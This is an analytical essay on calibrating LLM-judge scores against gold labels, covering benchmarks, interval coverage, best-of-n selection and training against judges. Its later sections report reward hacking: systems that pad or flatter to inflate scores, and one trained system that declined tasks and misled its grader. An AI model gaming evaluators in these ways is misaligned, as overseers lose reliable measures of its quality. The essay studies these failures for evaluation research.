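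Estimating the effect of length also requires enough labels. With 50 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.18, the effect of one standard deviation of length has a standard error of about 0.18/√50 = 0.025, even if length is unrelated to the score. For a target whose answers are two standard deviations longer than average, this alone contributes a standard error of about 0.05. Both standard errors are larger when length and score are correlated, as they are when the judge has a length bias. The ridge penalty makes the estimate more stable but leaves part of the length bias uncorrected.

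The last condition is that length must relate to quality in the same way in the target system as in the labelled sample, because length measures padding only indirectly. If the base system's long answers repeat themselves, the fit discounts long answers. That discount will underrate a new system whose answers are long because they include useful detail, so the covariate replaces a bias in favour of long answers with a bias against them.

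The first stage cannot directly correct for features that the evaluator has not measured. Suppose two answers each have 300 words and a judge score of 0.7, but 0.1 of the second answer's score is due to flattery. The first stage receives identical inputs for both answers, so it must return the same prediction. More labels would make that shared prediction more accurate, but they could not separate the two answers. At most, the fit can use length as a proxy for flattery if flattering answers tend to be longer, and this proxy fails when a system writes short, flattering answers.

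To correct for flattery, the evaluator would need to measure it in every response, probably with another model. That measurement will have errors too, and a system might learn to flatter in ways the measurement misses. Self-preference is easier to measure, since the evaluator knows which model wrote each response. But a sample from only one system can't show how authorship affects scores. With labels from every system, the fit could include a separate adjustment for each, which would have much the same effect as adding each system's mean residual to its calibrated average.

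### What the variance theorem proves

Landesberg and Narayan support the projection principle with a theoretical result they call Efficiency via Model Restriction. They present it as a standard principle from statistical theory and say that only their systematic application of it is new. The result concerns the efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples under a given set of assumptions.

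To find the bound, statisticians consider all the ways the true distribution of the data could change slightly without breaking the assumptions. These directions of change form the tangent space. The bound is the squared length of a particular vector in that space, the canonical gradient, divided by the sample size. A stronger assumption can rule out some directions, leaving a smaller space. The new gradient is the projection of the old one onto that smaller space, and a projection is never longer than the original vector. A correct assumption therefore never raises the bound, and the bound stays the same if the assumption leaves the tangent space unchanged.

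The assumption of a rising curve generally doesn't shrink that space if the true curve rises strictly. Suppose the true curve has a slope of at least 0.5 everywhere, and we add a small positive multiple ε of a smooth function h whose slope never drops below −10. The sum has a slope of at least 0.5 − 10ε, so it still rises for any ε below 0.05. The same argument works for every smooth h with a bounded slope, and such functions can approximate any other direction as closely as we like. Monotonicity therefore rules out no direction, so the theorem's case of no gain applies.

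For example, suppose a judge marks from 1 to 5, the true average labels at marks 3 and 4 are 0.50 and 0.60, and labels at each mark have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 15 labels at each mark, the observed averages for marks 3 and 4 come out in the wrong order about 9% of the time. PAVA then pools them, which usually helps. With 150 labels at each mark, the chance of the wrong order is less than one in 100,000. The isotonic fit is then almost always identical to the five plain averages, so it has the same variance.

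Assuming monotonicity can improve the estimated curve in small samples, but the benefit fades as labels accumulate. It can last longer if the true curve has flat stretches, because even a slight dip there would violate the assumption. The theorem's comparison of tangent spaces does not capture this longer-lasting benefit, because forbidding dips while allowing rises does not remove a direction together with its opposite.

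The paper's own bound for the Direct method leads to the same conclusion. The bound is the variance formula for the corrected estimate, with the true calibration curve as f. Knowing that f must rise changes neither term, so any method that estimates f accurately enough can achieve the same precision.

Majorization limits the spread of the fitted values within a sample, but this does not make their average more precise either. Precision depends on how much the average varies from one sample to the next. Over the labelled responses, the average calibrated score always equals the average label, so the two averages vary equally between samples.

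Unlike the other restrictions that Landesberg and Narayan discuss, mean sufficiency is an equality and rules out directions, including every one in which padded and concise answers with the same score have different labels. It can therefore lower the bound on variance. But a judge with a length bias violates mean sufficiency, so the evaluator reduces variance by assuming that the exploitable errors don't exist.

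Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that projecting onto a false restriction introduces bias, and rely on diagnostics to catch it. But monotonicity may still hold when a system exploits a judge. In the padding example, the expected label rises linearly with the score, so the restriction is correct, but the target's calibrated average is still 0.08 too high. The error comes from how padding differs between systems, which a restriction on the base system's curve does not limit.

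Such a bias can do more damage when the variance is smaller. If a calibrated average is 0.05 too high and has a standard error of 0.026, its nominal 95% interval contains the true average about half the time. Quadrupling both the responses and the base system's labels would halve the standard error but leave the bias at 0.05, so the interval would contain the true average only about 3% of the time.

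## How well has the method worked in published tests?

Landesberg and Narayan built a benchmark to test Causal Judge Evaluation. They drew 5,000 opening prompts in English from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and kept the 4,961 prompts with complete data for every method they compared. Five systems answered each prompt:

- The base system was Llama 3.3 70B, told to be a helpful assistant.
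- The clone was the same model with the same instruction but a different random seed.
- The prompted system was Llama 3.3 70B, told to imagine several answers and give the one that would most improve the user's life.
- The larger system was Llama 3.1 405B.
- The unhelpful system was Llama 3.3 70B, told to confuse and mislead the user.

GPT-4.1 nano, the judge, scored all of the roughly 25,000 responses from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 scored them again to supply the gold labels. Landesberg and Narayan therefore knew each system's true average by GPT-5's standard. They could hide some of the labels, run a method on the rest, and compare its estimate with the true average. They tried five label shares from 5% to 100% and five sample sizes from 500 prompts to the full set, with 50 random seeds for each combination, so each method had 1,250 runs.

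### Levels improved more than rankings

These are the averages over all the runs, with labels on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Raw judge scores | Monotone curve | Two-stage with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a system's average | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Best system correctly identified | 79.6% | 84.1% | 89.5% |

The error figures leave out the unhelpful system, because the base system's curve doesn't hold for it. The ranking figures include it.

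The monotone curve removed almost three-quarters of the error in the averages but raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. We would expect a small gain in ordering, because a rising curve cannot reorder two systems when one has the larger share of scores above every threshold. The version that included length raised the share by another 2.6 points, for a total of 3.5, but had slightly more error. That version also replaced the plain curve with a more flexible two-stage fit, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the gain came from length itself.

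The ranking figures come from the ten possible pairs of five systems, but only five of those pairs test whether a method can detect a real difference between ordinary systems. Four of the others include the unhelpful system. If every method always put that system last, the remaining six pairs came out right about 85% of the time with raw scores, 86% with the monotone curve and 91% with length. One of those six compares the base system with its clone, which differ only by chance, so a method that ordered the other nine pairs perfectly and guessed on this one would average 95%.

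The reported errors are probably a little too small. Landesberg and Narayan subtracted an allowance for sampling noise in the gold labels and set its variance at 0.25/n, the highest value possible for labels between 0 and 1. At 500 prompts the allowance is 0.0005, about the same as the square of the 0.022 error reported for the monotone curve. Real quality scores vary less than this maximum, so the subtraction also removes some genuine error. It barely affects the error of the raw scores, which is much larger.

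Reweighting the base system's old responses worked much worse. The plain version ordered 38% of pairs correctly and a version with stabilised weights ordered 47% correctly, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Most intervals were too narrow

None of the 95% intervals computed from raw judge scores contained the true average in any of the 50 seeds. They were narrow intervals around the wrong number. Calibration moved the estimates closer to the truth, but coverage still depended heavily on how the interval allowed for error in the curve:

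| Share of responses labelled | Curve treated as fixed | Jackknife | Bootstrap with corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% | 96% |
| 25% | 42% | 84% | 97% |
| 50% | 56% | 87% | 97% |

Each figure summarises 600 intervals, one for each combination of four sample sizes, 50 seeds and the three target systems to which the curve transferred. At label shares of 5% and 25%, coverage at individual sample sizes ranged from 15% to 52% when the curve was treated as fixed, 70% to 89% with the jackknife, and 93% to 99% with the bootstrap.

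The fixed-curve intervals failed because they greatly understated the error. With 5% of the data labeled, the actual errors divided by the reported standard errors had a standard deviation of 9.0, when it should have been about 1. The jackknife reduced this to 3.1 and the bootstrap to 0.98. The bootstrap intervals also used the average corrected with held-out residuals, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of resampling from that of the correction.

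### What the saving depends on

With all 5,000 prompts and 5% labels, calibration put 99% of pairs in the right order at about a fourteenth of the cost of full labelling. Labelling all 25,000 responses with GPT-5 would cost $55.00. Judging every response cost $3.50 and labelling 250 of them cost $0.55, a total of $4.05.

The saving is this large because five systems share one set of 250 labels. For a single system, Landesberg and Narayan put the reduction at 8.8 times. The 99% is for the largest sample, and the average over all sample sizes and label shares is 94%. The $4.05 doesn't include audits. At the same price per label, auditing four target systems with 50 to 200 labels each would add $0.44 to $1.76 and lower the saving to between 9 and 12 times.

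Comparing the cost of calibration with that of full labelling favours calibration, because an evaluator could instead spend the same $4.05 entirely on gold labels. That would buy about 1,840 labels, or 368 per system. If labels have a standard deviation of 0.25, each system's average would have a standard error of 0.013. With 250 shared labels and a calibrated score that correlates with the label at 0.7, the standard error is about 0.012, provided that the calibration curve holds across systems. At these prices, calibration might therefore have improved estimates of absolute levels very little. It should do better at ranking, because errors in the shared curve partly cancel when systems are compared, but the published cost comparison doesn't test it against spending the whole budget on gold labels.

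Landesberg and Narayan's own formula for dividing a budget also suggests that 5% is too few labels. Suppose the variance of the estimate is a/n + b/m for n judge scores and m gold labels, which cost c_S and c_Y each. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

m/n = √(c_S / c_Y) × √(b / a)

In the paper's example with 1,000 prompts, a judge score costs 0.064 times as much as a gold label and b/a is 0.45, so the best share of prompts to gold-label is about 17%. When five systems use the same labels, the formula gives 38%. The paper uses 5% to keep the cost down.

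Calibration would save more money if the labels came from human experts. If an expert's mark costs hundreds of times as much as a judge score, collecting 250 marks instead of 25,000 could save almost 99% of the cost. But 250 would be enough only if the judge's scores tracked the experts' marks about as closely as GPT-4.1 nano's scores tracked GPT-5's.

### The audits caught an obvious failure

Landesberg and Narayan audited the four target systems with 25% of responses labelled. The clone, the prompted system and the larger system passed. The unhelpful system failed with a mean residual of −0.31, meaning its calibrated scores were, on average, far higher than GPT-5's.

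The passes are fairly strong evidence that any bias is small. If the audits used a quarter of the 4,961 prompts, each had about 1,240 labels. With a residual standard deviation of 0.2 and the correction for four tests, such an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.019. The 50 to 200 labels that Landesberg and Narayan recommend for ordinary use would detect only much larger biases.

The unhelpful system failed its audit but still ranked last. The paper gives its "corrected value" as about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the others. This is probably the calibrated average before the correction of −0.31, which would make GPT-5's true average about 0.17. The 0.48 can't already include the correction, because the calibrated average would then have been 0.79 and ranked the unhelpful system first, getting four of the ten pairs wrong and limiting accuracy to 60%.

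A system told to mislead its users is an easy case for an audit. With 50 labels and the same residual standard deviation, a bias of 0.31 is about 11 standard errors from zero. The benchmark doesn't include the harder case of a competitive system whose style inflates its score by 0.03. It also has little variety, since all five systems are Llama models and four are the same model.

### A test with computer code

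In a second test, Landesberg and Narayan used gold labels that don't depend on a model's opinion. The test covered 257 exercises from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with unit tests that check the code's output, and included 974 solutions per system. The judge, GPT-4o mini, estimated the probability that each solution would pass its tests, and the gold label was 1 if it passed and 0 if it didn't. They fitted a monotone curve using GPT-4o's solutions, then applied it to solutions from GPT-4o with two other prompts, GPT-4o mini, and a system told to write faulty code.

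GPT-4o with the other prompts passed the audits. GPT-4o mini failed with a mean residual of −0.065 and the faulty system with −0.280, and Landesberg and Narayan left both out of the error figures. The middle row below gives their results for the two systems that passed. The last row is a rough calculation of the error we would expect from ignoring the judge altogether and giving both systems the average of the base system's labels:

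| Gold labels | 49 | 97 | 244 | 487 | 974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of raw judge scores | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Error after calibration | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Expected error without the judge | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.011 |

Calibration did barely better than ignoring the judge, which works here because the three systems had almost identical pass rates (87.4%, 87.2% and 87.4%). The calculation treats the labels as independent, although several solutions answer the same exercise, so small differences between the last two rows mean little. The error reduction of up to 84% shows that the base system's labels were useful, but it is weak evidence that the judge was useful. The error figures for Chatbot Arena are open to a similar doubt, since the ordinary systems there all averaged around 0.75. This doubt doesn't apply to the rankings,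 because giving every system the same average would leave them tied.

Landesberg and Narayan attribute GPT-4o mini's residual of −0.065 to the model judging its own code, and they sensibly warn against letting a model judge itself without an audit. A simpler explanation is that the judge could barely tell working code from broken code, which would produce the same residual without any self-preference. GPT-4o mini's true pass rate was 80.9%, so its calibrated average was 87.4%, the same as the base system's pass rate. The faulty system's calibrated average was 84.0%, although only 56.0% of its solutions passed, so the calibrated scores showed only about a tenth of that system's real shortfall from the base system.

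Landesberg and Narayan also report a Youden's J of only 0.05 for judging code, which supports this explanation. Youden's J is the share of good items a judge accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts, so a useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Having an unrelated model judge the same solutions could have shown whether self-preference contributed.

### Tests with human labels

The Arena benchmark is limited evidence about human labels, because its gold labels came from another OpenAI model with the same grading instructions as the judge. The method's developers also ran the tests themselves, and no independent team appears to have repeated them. Landesberg and Narayan cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who also found 0% coverage for intervals that ignore judge bias. That finding confirms the problem with raw scores but doesn't test the calibration method.

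Other researchers have used isotonic regression to calibrate judge scores to human labels, with less encouraging results. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge configurations on 4,501 ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks, given on a 1 to 9 scale by people with experience in the relevant occupation. The raw judge scores were often far from the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.7, the most severe judge, averaged 3.23 points lower. On tasks that hadn't been used to fit the curve, isotonic calibration reduced the average bias to at most 0.003 points for every configuration with nearly complete data.

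The calibrated scores were much worse at predicting individual ratings, and the best of them explained only 8.5% of the variance. Each response had a single rating, so part of the unexplained variance comes from differences between workers, and the judges may track the quality of the work better than this figure suggests. But the noise still limits how much money the evaluator can save on ratings by using the judge. At 8.5%, even unlimited judge scores would make an estimate from 50 ratings only about as precise as one from 55 ratings alone. When Lyu and Thompson tested estimates that combined judge scores with a small set of ratings, the typical estimate was no more precise than one from the ratings alone, and the intervals were wider.

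The study also shows that calibrated scores can mislead when the evaluator needs something other than an average. Workers rated 61.1% of the responses 7 or higher, which counted as acceptable, but the share of calibrated scores of at least 7 was typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Suppose responses with a certain judge score have an average rating of 6.8, and workers accept 55% of them. All of these responses get a calibrated score of 6.8, so none count as acceptable. Using acceptance as the gold label, recorded as 1 or 0, and fitting the curve to it reduced the error to 0.1 points or less, although a constant fitted to the labels did about as well without any judge.

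*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods, including isotonic regression, on five collections of human marks from 1 to 5. Fourteen of them produced significantly better scores than the raw judge. Calibration did not improve the ranking of responses, and the median rank correlation with the human marks was 0.494 both before and after. Calibration also did little to improve the ranking in the Arena benchmark.

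Quantile matching was the best overall method in the comparison by Subasic and colleagues, although it is a version of the equipercentile mapping that did worse than a straight line in Sunkavalli's essay study. Sunkavalli measured squared error, whereas Subasic and colleagues measured absolute error, the share of exact matches, and how closely the distribution of scores resembled the human one. None of these measures the error in a system's average score, so an evaluator who wants that average should give the ranking by Subasic and colleagues little weight. The evidence also conflicts on the shape of the distribution, as Subasic and colleagues cite a larger comparison of models by Inoshita and colleagues (2026) in which isotonic regression matched the human distribution best.

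How well calibration worked depended more on the task than on the method. Most methods came within 5% of the reference error on four of the five collections, but none did on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own grading rubric. We would expect this if a judge's scale changes from prompt to prompt. For methods fitted in one go, using the whole pool of labels instead of a tenth of it reduced the error by only 4.3%.

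Isotonic regression can also overfit its labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combined the verdicts of many judges into a probability that an answer was correct. The combined probabilities took few distinct values, and the isotonic fit memorised the labels. The paper recommends smoother curves with few parameters. Overfitting matters most when the evaluator needs a probability for each item. If all 12 labelled answers in the top group are correct, the isotonic fit gives that group a probability of exactly 1, which treats any later mistake in that group as impossible. Recording 1.00 instead of 0.97 for a small group makes little difference to a system's average.

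In the hospital study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, the three LLM jurors agreed much more closely after calibration against expert marks. Fitting every juror to the same experts would produce some of that agreement automatically, because it removes differences in the jurors' average severity.

None of these human-label studies fits a curve to one system's responses and applies it to another's, which is the hardest part of the Arena benchmark. Lyu and Thompson used different tasks and workers for fitting and testing, but the same models wrote the responses for both. Subasic and colleagues held out 30% of the data within each collection. There has been little testing of whether a curve fitted to human labels for one system gives the right average for another.

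## What happens when a system is selected or trained to score well?

The published tests applied the curve to systems that nobody had tuned against the judge, including the unhelpful system, which was told to mislead its users rather than to score well. The library's documentation, *CJE*, describes the same kind of use, measuring whether, and by how much, a new version beats the current one. But developers also use judge scores to decide which response a user sees, which version to release, and which behaviour to reinforce in training. The score then affects which responses there are to measure, so a curve fitted beforehand may no longer describe them.

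### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-n selection, a system writes n responses to a prompt and uses the one the judge scores highest. Because the calibration curve never decreases, the response with the top raw score also has the top calibrated score, though others may tie with it. On the curve fitted to eight responses, raw scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 become calibrated scores of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.60. The third candidate has the highest raw score, but it ties with the second after calibration. If the tie is broken by raw score, the third candidate is still selected, so calibration doesn't change the result.

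*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) states that best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a strictly increasing rescaling of their scores doesn't change which one is chosen. Calibration matters more when a decision depends on the size of the score. For example, the method in *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses calibrated scores to decide how many answers to sample for each question, but still uses uncalibrated scores to pick the final answer.

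### Predicting the winner's label

Calibration can also tell the evaluator how good the chosen responses are. Suppose the candidates are independent draws from the distribution that supplied the labelled sample, and the choice depends only on their judge scores. Then

E[Y | S = s, chosen] = E[Y | S = s] = f(s)

Whether a response wins depends on its own score and its rivals' scores. The rivals' scores carry no information about its label, so once we know its score, we learn nothing more about its label from the fact that it won.

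With the noisy judge from the earlier example, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates would have an average raw score of about 0.90 but an average label of 0.82, because noise tends to raise the winner's score. Its calibrated score would also average 0.82. The calibrated score would still match the average label if the judge instead overrates padded responses and the amount of padding varies among the candidates. Winners are more padded than the average response, but so were the high-scoring responses in the labelled sample, so the calibration curve already corrects for the padding.

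This result is derived, and it requires a calibration curve that is accurate at the winners' scores. With m labelled responses and n candidates, the chance that the winner scores above every labelled response is n/(n + m), because each of the n + m responses is equally likely to score highest. With 50 labels, this chance is 24% for the best of 16 and 56% for the best of 64. Even for the best of three, it exceeds the 5% limit that Landesberg and Narayan set for scores outside the labelled range. An evaluator who plans to use best-of-n should therefore label extra high-scoring responses or label the winners.

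Differences between prompts break the result even with unlimited labels. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and all answers to a given prompt are equally good. Answers to easy prompts score 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, and answers to hard ones score 0.4 or 0.6. The true curve then converts 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to themselves:

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
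| True label of every answer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Calibrated average, one answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Calibrated average, best of four | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The calibrated average rises by 0.09 although nothing has improved. In the labelled sample, half the answers that scored 0.6 came from easy prompts. Among the winners that score 0.6, 15 out of 16 come from hard prompts, so their average label is 0.425 instead of 0.60. Candidates for the same prompt share its difficulty, so a rival's score helps predict a response's label. Calibration can also understate what selection gains, because if the judge is lenient on some prompts for no good reason, the curve is too flat for comparing answers to the same prompt.

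### When more candidates make the choice worse

Gui and colleagues avoid mixing prompts by ranking each answer only against others to the same prompt. Let u be the share of a prompt's answers that score lower, and Q(u) the average gold label at that rank. The best of N answers then has an expected label of

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. As N grows, the weight moves to the top ranks. With N = 64, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile. If Q never falls, more candidates never hurt. V can decline only if Q turns down somewhere.

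Whether a higher score still means a better response depends on the judge's errors. If the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, a higher score always means higher expected quality. If the judge occasionally makes enormous errors, the highest scores mostly reflect those errors, and the expected quality of the top-scoring responses falls back towards the average. It can fall below the average if the judge's errors are larger for poor responses.

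An isotonic curve cannot show such a decline, since the calibrated average of the winners cannot fall as N grows. But calibration can reduce the damage if ties are broken at random. Suppose answers fall equally often into low, middle and top score bands, with average labels of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. With many candidates, selecting by raw score almost always picks an answer from the top band, for an average of 0.5. Isotonic regression pools the middle and top bands, so a random choice among the tied candidates averages 0.6. The projection test implies that random tie-breaking is never worse on average than following the raw score, provided that the fit reflects the true Q and the evaluator ranks answers within each prompt. The benefit depends on having labels at the top of the range, and it is lost if the raw score is used to break ties.

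Measured declines are uncommon with recent reward models. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt and correctness as the gold label. In six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code, answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average. One model did best with two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points worse with 32. Three others did worse than a random choice from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at 32 candidates. Using half the data to choose a limit on the number of candidates recovered 9.2 points on the other half across the six combinations.

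Weak reward models fail more readily. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which used models trained on 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons, quality first rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and found a sharper decline when the reward model had learned from few or noisy labels. A softer rule, which picks high-scoring responses more often but not always, reduced the decline. Such a rule depends on the distances between scores, so applying a monotone curve to the scores would change the choices even without ties.

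### Choosing among many versions

Developers may also try many prompts or models and keep the one with the highest calibrated average. Landesberg and Narayan warn that this creates a winner's curse, where the leader's estimate is probably too high. They advise controlling false discoveries and choosing the important comparisons in advance. They leave intervals that account for the selection to future work.

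Choosing the version with the highest calibrated score favours versions whose scores the curve overstates most, and intervals for sampling error do not account for this. Suppose 20 versions have true averages with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the curve overstates or understates each by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.03. If both are normally distributed, the apparent winner will lead the average version by about 0.067, of which 0.047 is calibration error. Labelling fresh responses from the winner and the current version corrects this with relatively few labels, since the other versions need none.

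An automatic optimiser can make the problem worse by searching for whatever raises the score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), one rewrote a system's prompt so that every explanation contained vocabulary the judge scored highly, which raised the scores without improving the substance. The judge had been tuned to match human labels on 15 code directories, where it agreed with them 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 repositories it agreed only 51.9%.

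### Why training differs from selection

Best-of-n can only select from responses the system already generates. Reinforcement learning assigns a reward to each response and adjusts the system's weights to make high-reward responses more likely.

In one idealised case, training would leave the curve intact. Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the system for moving away from its original behaviour. If the reward is the calibrated score R and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible system gives response a to prompt x the probability

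p_new(a | x) ∝ p_old(a | x) × exp(R / β)

If two responses to the same prompt have the same judge score, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. The average label at each score therefore stays the same for that prompt, as it does in best-of-n.

Real training changes many responses at once. A system rewarded for a few padded answers may learn to pad everything, including weak answers that used to score 5 and now score 7. The average label at a score of 7 then falls, and the curve fitted before training overstates it. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as this kind of failure, in which the measured reward correlates with the true reward for a reference system but the correlation breaks down under optimisation. Even the idealised system can fail if the penalty is weak, because it will favour responses too rare to appear in the labelled sample. *Catastrophic Goodhart*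 (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) shows that a KL penalty doesn't prevent this when the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows.

When a system is trained on isotonically calibrated scores, its reward depends on the shape of the curve. Raising the judge's score within a flat block doesn't change the reward, but a small increase that crosses a step raises it by the step's full height. Clamping removes any extra reward for scores above the highest labelled score, but a terrible response that scores that high still gets the maximum reward.

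Even small steps matter in GRPO, a common training method. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If four of eight responses fall just below a step and four just above, their normalized rewards are −1 and +1 whether the step is 0.20 high or 0.02. A tiny step caused by one label that was too high can therefore affect training as much as a real difference in quality.

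These effects may change how fast a system learns to exploit the judge, but a system whose responses all get the maximum judge score still gets the maximum calibrated score for each of them. At best, a wide flat block at the top of the calibration curve lets training stop before it reaches the most extreme responses.

No published experiment appears to have trained a system on isotonically calibrated judge scores and tracked its gold labels. The most similar method is the transformation in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). It compares a response's reward with those of reference responses to the same prompt and passes each difference through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The curve is steepest where the two rewards are equal, so a response already far above the references gains little from scoring higher. Like clamping, this caps the reward. But the curve is fixed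 in advance, not learned from gold labels, and preserves the order of responses to a prompt.

### What happened when systems trained against judges

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that optimising against a learned reward model first raises and then lowers the score from a separate "gold" model. Liu, Yu and colleagues used the same design with LLM judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). A large model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied gold scores from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores, then trained three systems against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

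Most systems trained against judges that scored without reasoning first eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Before training began, the largest of these judges agreed closely with the gold scores on held-out responses (0.88, where 1 is perfect). It had used far more labels than an isotonic fit normally would, and its scores were already close to the gold scale. This is strong evidence that a judge can be accurate on existing responses and still fail on responses from a system trained against it. An isotonic curve fitted before training would have given the final responses its highest calibrated value.

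When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold scores rose too, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read 100 outputs from one system and found that it consistently declined the task and misled the grader about whether declining was right. GPT-4.1, judging a different benchmark, preferred this system's creative writing to a baseline's about 90% of the time. The system would probably have passed an audit against gpt-oss-120b, because the gold label had the same weakness as the judge.

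Because gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, they may be easier to mislead together than judges from several developers. For this reason, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate trained systems with a panel of three frontier judges from other model families. Having people read a sample of outputs would still be a more independent check.

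A judge's weakness may also be too rare to show up before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge built to accept one kind of wrong answer. A system seeded with these answers exploited the judge from step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 of them. A system that had not been seeded produced only five in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the judge. At that rate, even 5,000 labelled responses would probably not include one. The labelled sample can't show in advance what a system will learn to do once it finds such an answer.

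### Auditing and refitting during training

Developers could repeat Landesberg and Narayan's audit at each training checkpoint and refit the calibration curve whenever it fails the audit, instead of relying on the original curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar routine for detection, in which the training judge and a stronger judge both grade the system's responses every 20 steps. The warning sign is a widening gap between the two judges' scores. A fixed bias in either judge can't widen the gap, because it shifts that judge's scores by the same amount at every step.

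The cost of auditing during training depends on who supplies the labels. Auditing 100 responses every 20 steps takes 6,000 labels over 1,200 steps. These would cost about $13 at the price of GPT-5's labels in the Arena benchmark, or $30,000 with experts at $5 a label. Landesberg and Narayan estimate that audits add 10–20% to the initial cost of an evaluation and that this expense is spread over later evaluations. It is harder to spread in training because each checkpoint may behave differently from the last.

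Expert labels also take time. Liu and colleagues' runs covered about ten steps an hour, so experts would have to return 100 labels every two hours to avoid holding up training. Small audits also delay detection. By the earlier power calculation, 100 labels can easily miss a bias below about 0.056. If the bias grows by 0.01 every 20 steps, it reaches that size after about 110 steps, or 11 hours. Testing 60 checkpoints at the 5% level would almost certainly produce a false alarm, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the detectable bias to about 0.084. Pooling the residuals from neighbouring checkpoints would help, but it would make a sudden change harder to notice.

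Refitting restores the average score for the current checkpoint, which is enough for reporting its quality, but it has less effect on further training. If every response has become equally padded and the refit lowers all the calibrated scores by 0.08, the training signal stays the same, because GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt. The system can still gain by padding more.

A refit changes the incentive only if it changes the curve's shape. If higher scores now go with worse responses, the fitted curve becomes flat and stops rewarding both the trick and real improvement. With only 100 labels, the curve will usually keep some small rises caused by noise, and GRPO can amplify them. These limits are derived from theory, but Landesberg and Narayan audited only fixed systems and did not test whether repeated refitting stops a system from exploiting the judge's errors while it trains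 against the curve.

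## When does another correction work better?

Instead of isotonic regression, an evaluator could use a small labelled sample to fit a simpler curve, correct for the judge's error rates, or adjust only the final average and leave the individual scores alone. These methods rely on different assumptions about what stays the same between the labelled sample and the system under test, so the best choice depends mainly on where the labels came from.

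### Lines and smooth curves

The simplest alternative is a straight line, f(s) = a + b × s, fitted to the labelled sample by least squares. A slope above 1 stretches scores that the judge has compressed, and a slope below 1 shrinks noisy ones. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fits a separate line for each judge and rubric, with a weak prior that a is near 0 and b is near 1, the values for a judge that needs no correction.

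When the gold label is 0 or 1, a line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Platt scaling avoids this with an S-shaped logistic curve:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × s)))

Beta calibration adds a third parameter, so the curve can be asymmetric. A spline can follow more complicated shapes, but it may decrease in places unless the evaluator constrains it to never decrease.

Like isotonic regression, a least-squares line and a logistic curve fitted without a penalty both preserve the average of the labels. If b is positive, they also can't reverse the order of two responses. A line can have the wrong shape, but it doesn't have an isotonic curve's steps, which partly reflect noise.

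In the earlier example, where labels scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2 around a curve that rises by 0.5, an isotonic fit to 50 labels was typically off by about 0.06. Fitting a line requires estimating only two numbers, so the average squared error from noise is 2 × 0.2² / 50, which is a typical error of 0.04. If the true curve is straight, the line is more accurate, and it remains so with 400 labels.

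Now suppose the judge stops distinguishing good from very good responses, so the expected label rises steadily to 0.5 by the middle of the score range and then stays flat. The best straight line misses this curve by about 0.07 on average, however many labels are used to fit it. With 50 labels, the line and the isotonic fit have roughly the same error. With 400, the isotonic fit has about half the line's error. If a system's scores all fell in the top quarter of the range, the line would also overstate its average label by about 0.06.

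Published comparisons have found little difference between curve shapes. Subasic and colleagues tested corrections on marks from 1 to 5. The median absolute error was about 0.77 for raw scores, 0.57 after isotonic regression, and 0.55 after a straight-line fit. Their implementation of Causal Judge Evaluation also reached 0.55. The judges gave only whole marks, so an isotonic curve had at most five values to estimate and was unlikely to overfit much or do clearly better than a straight line.

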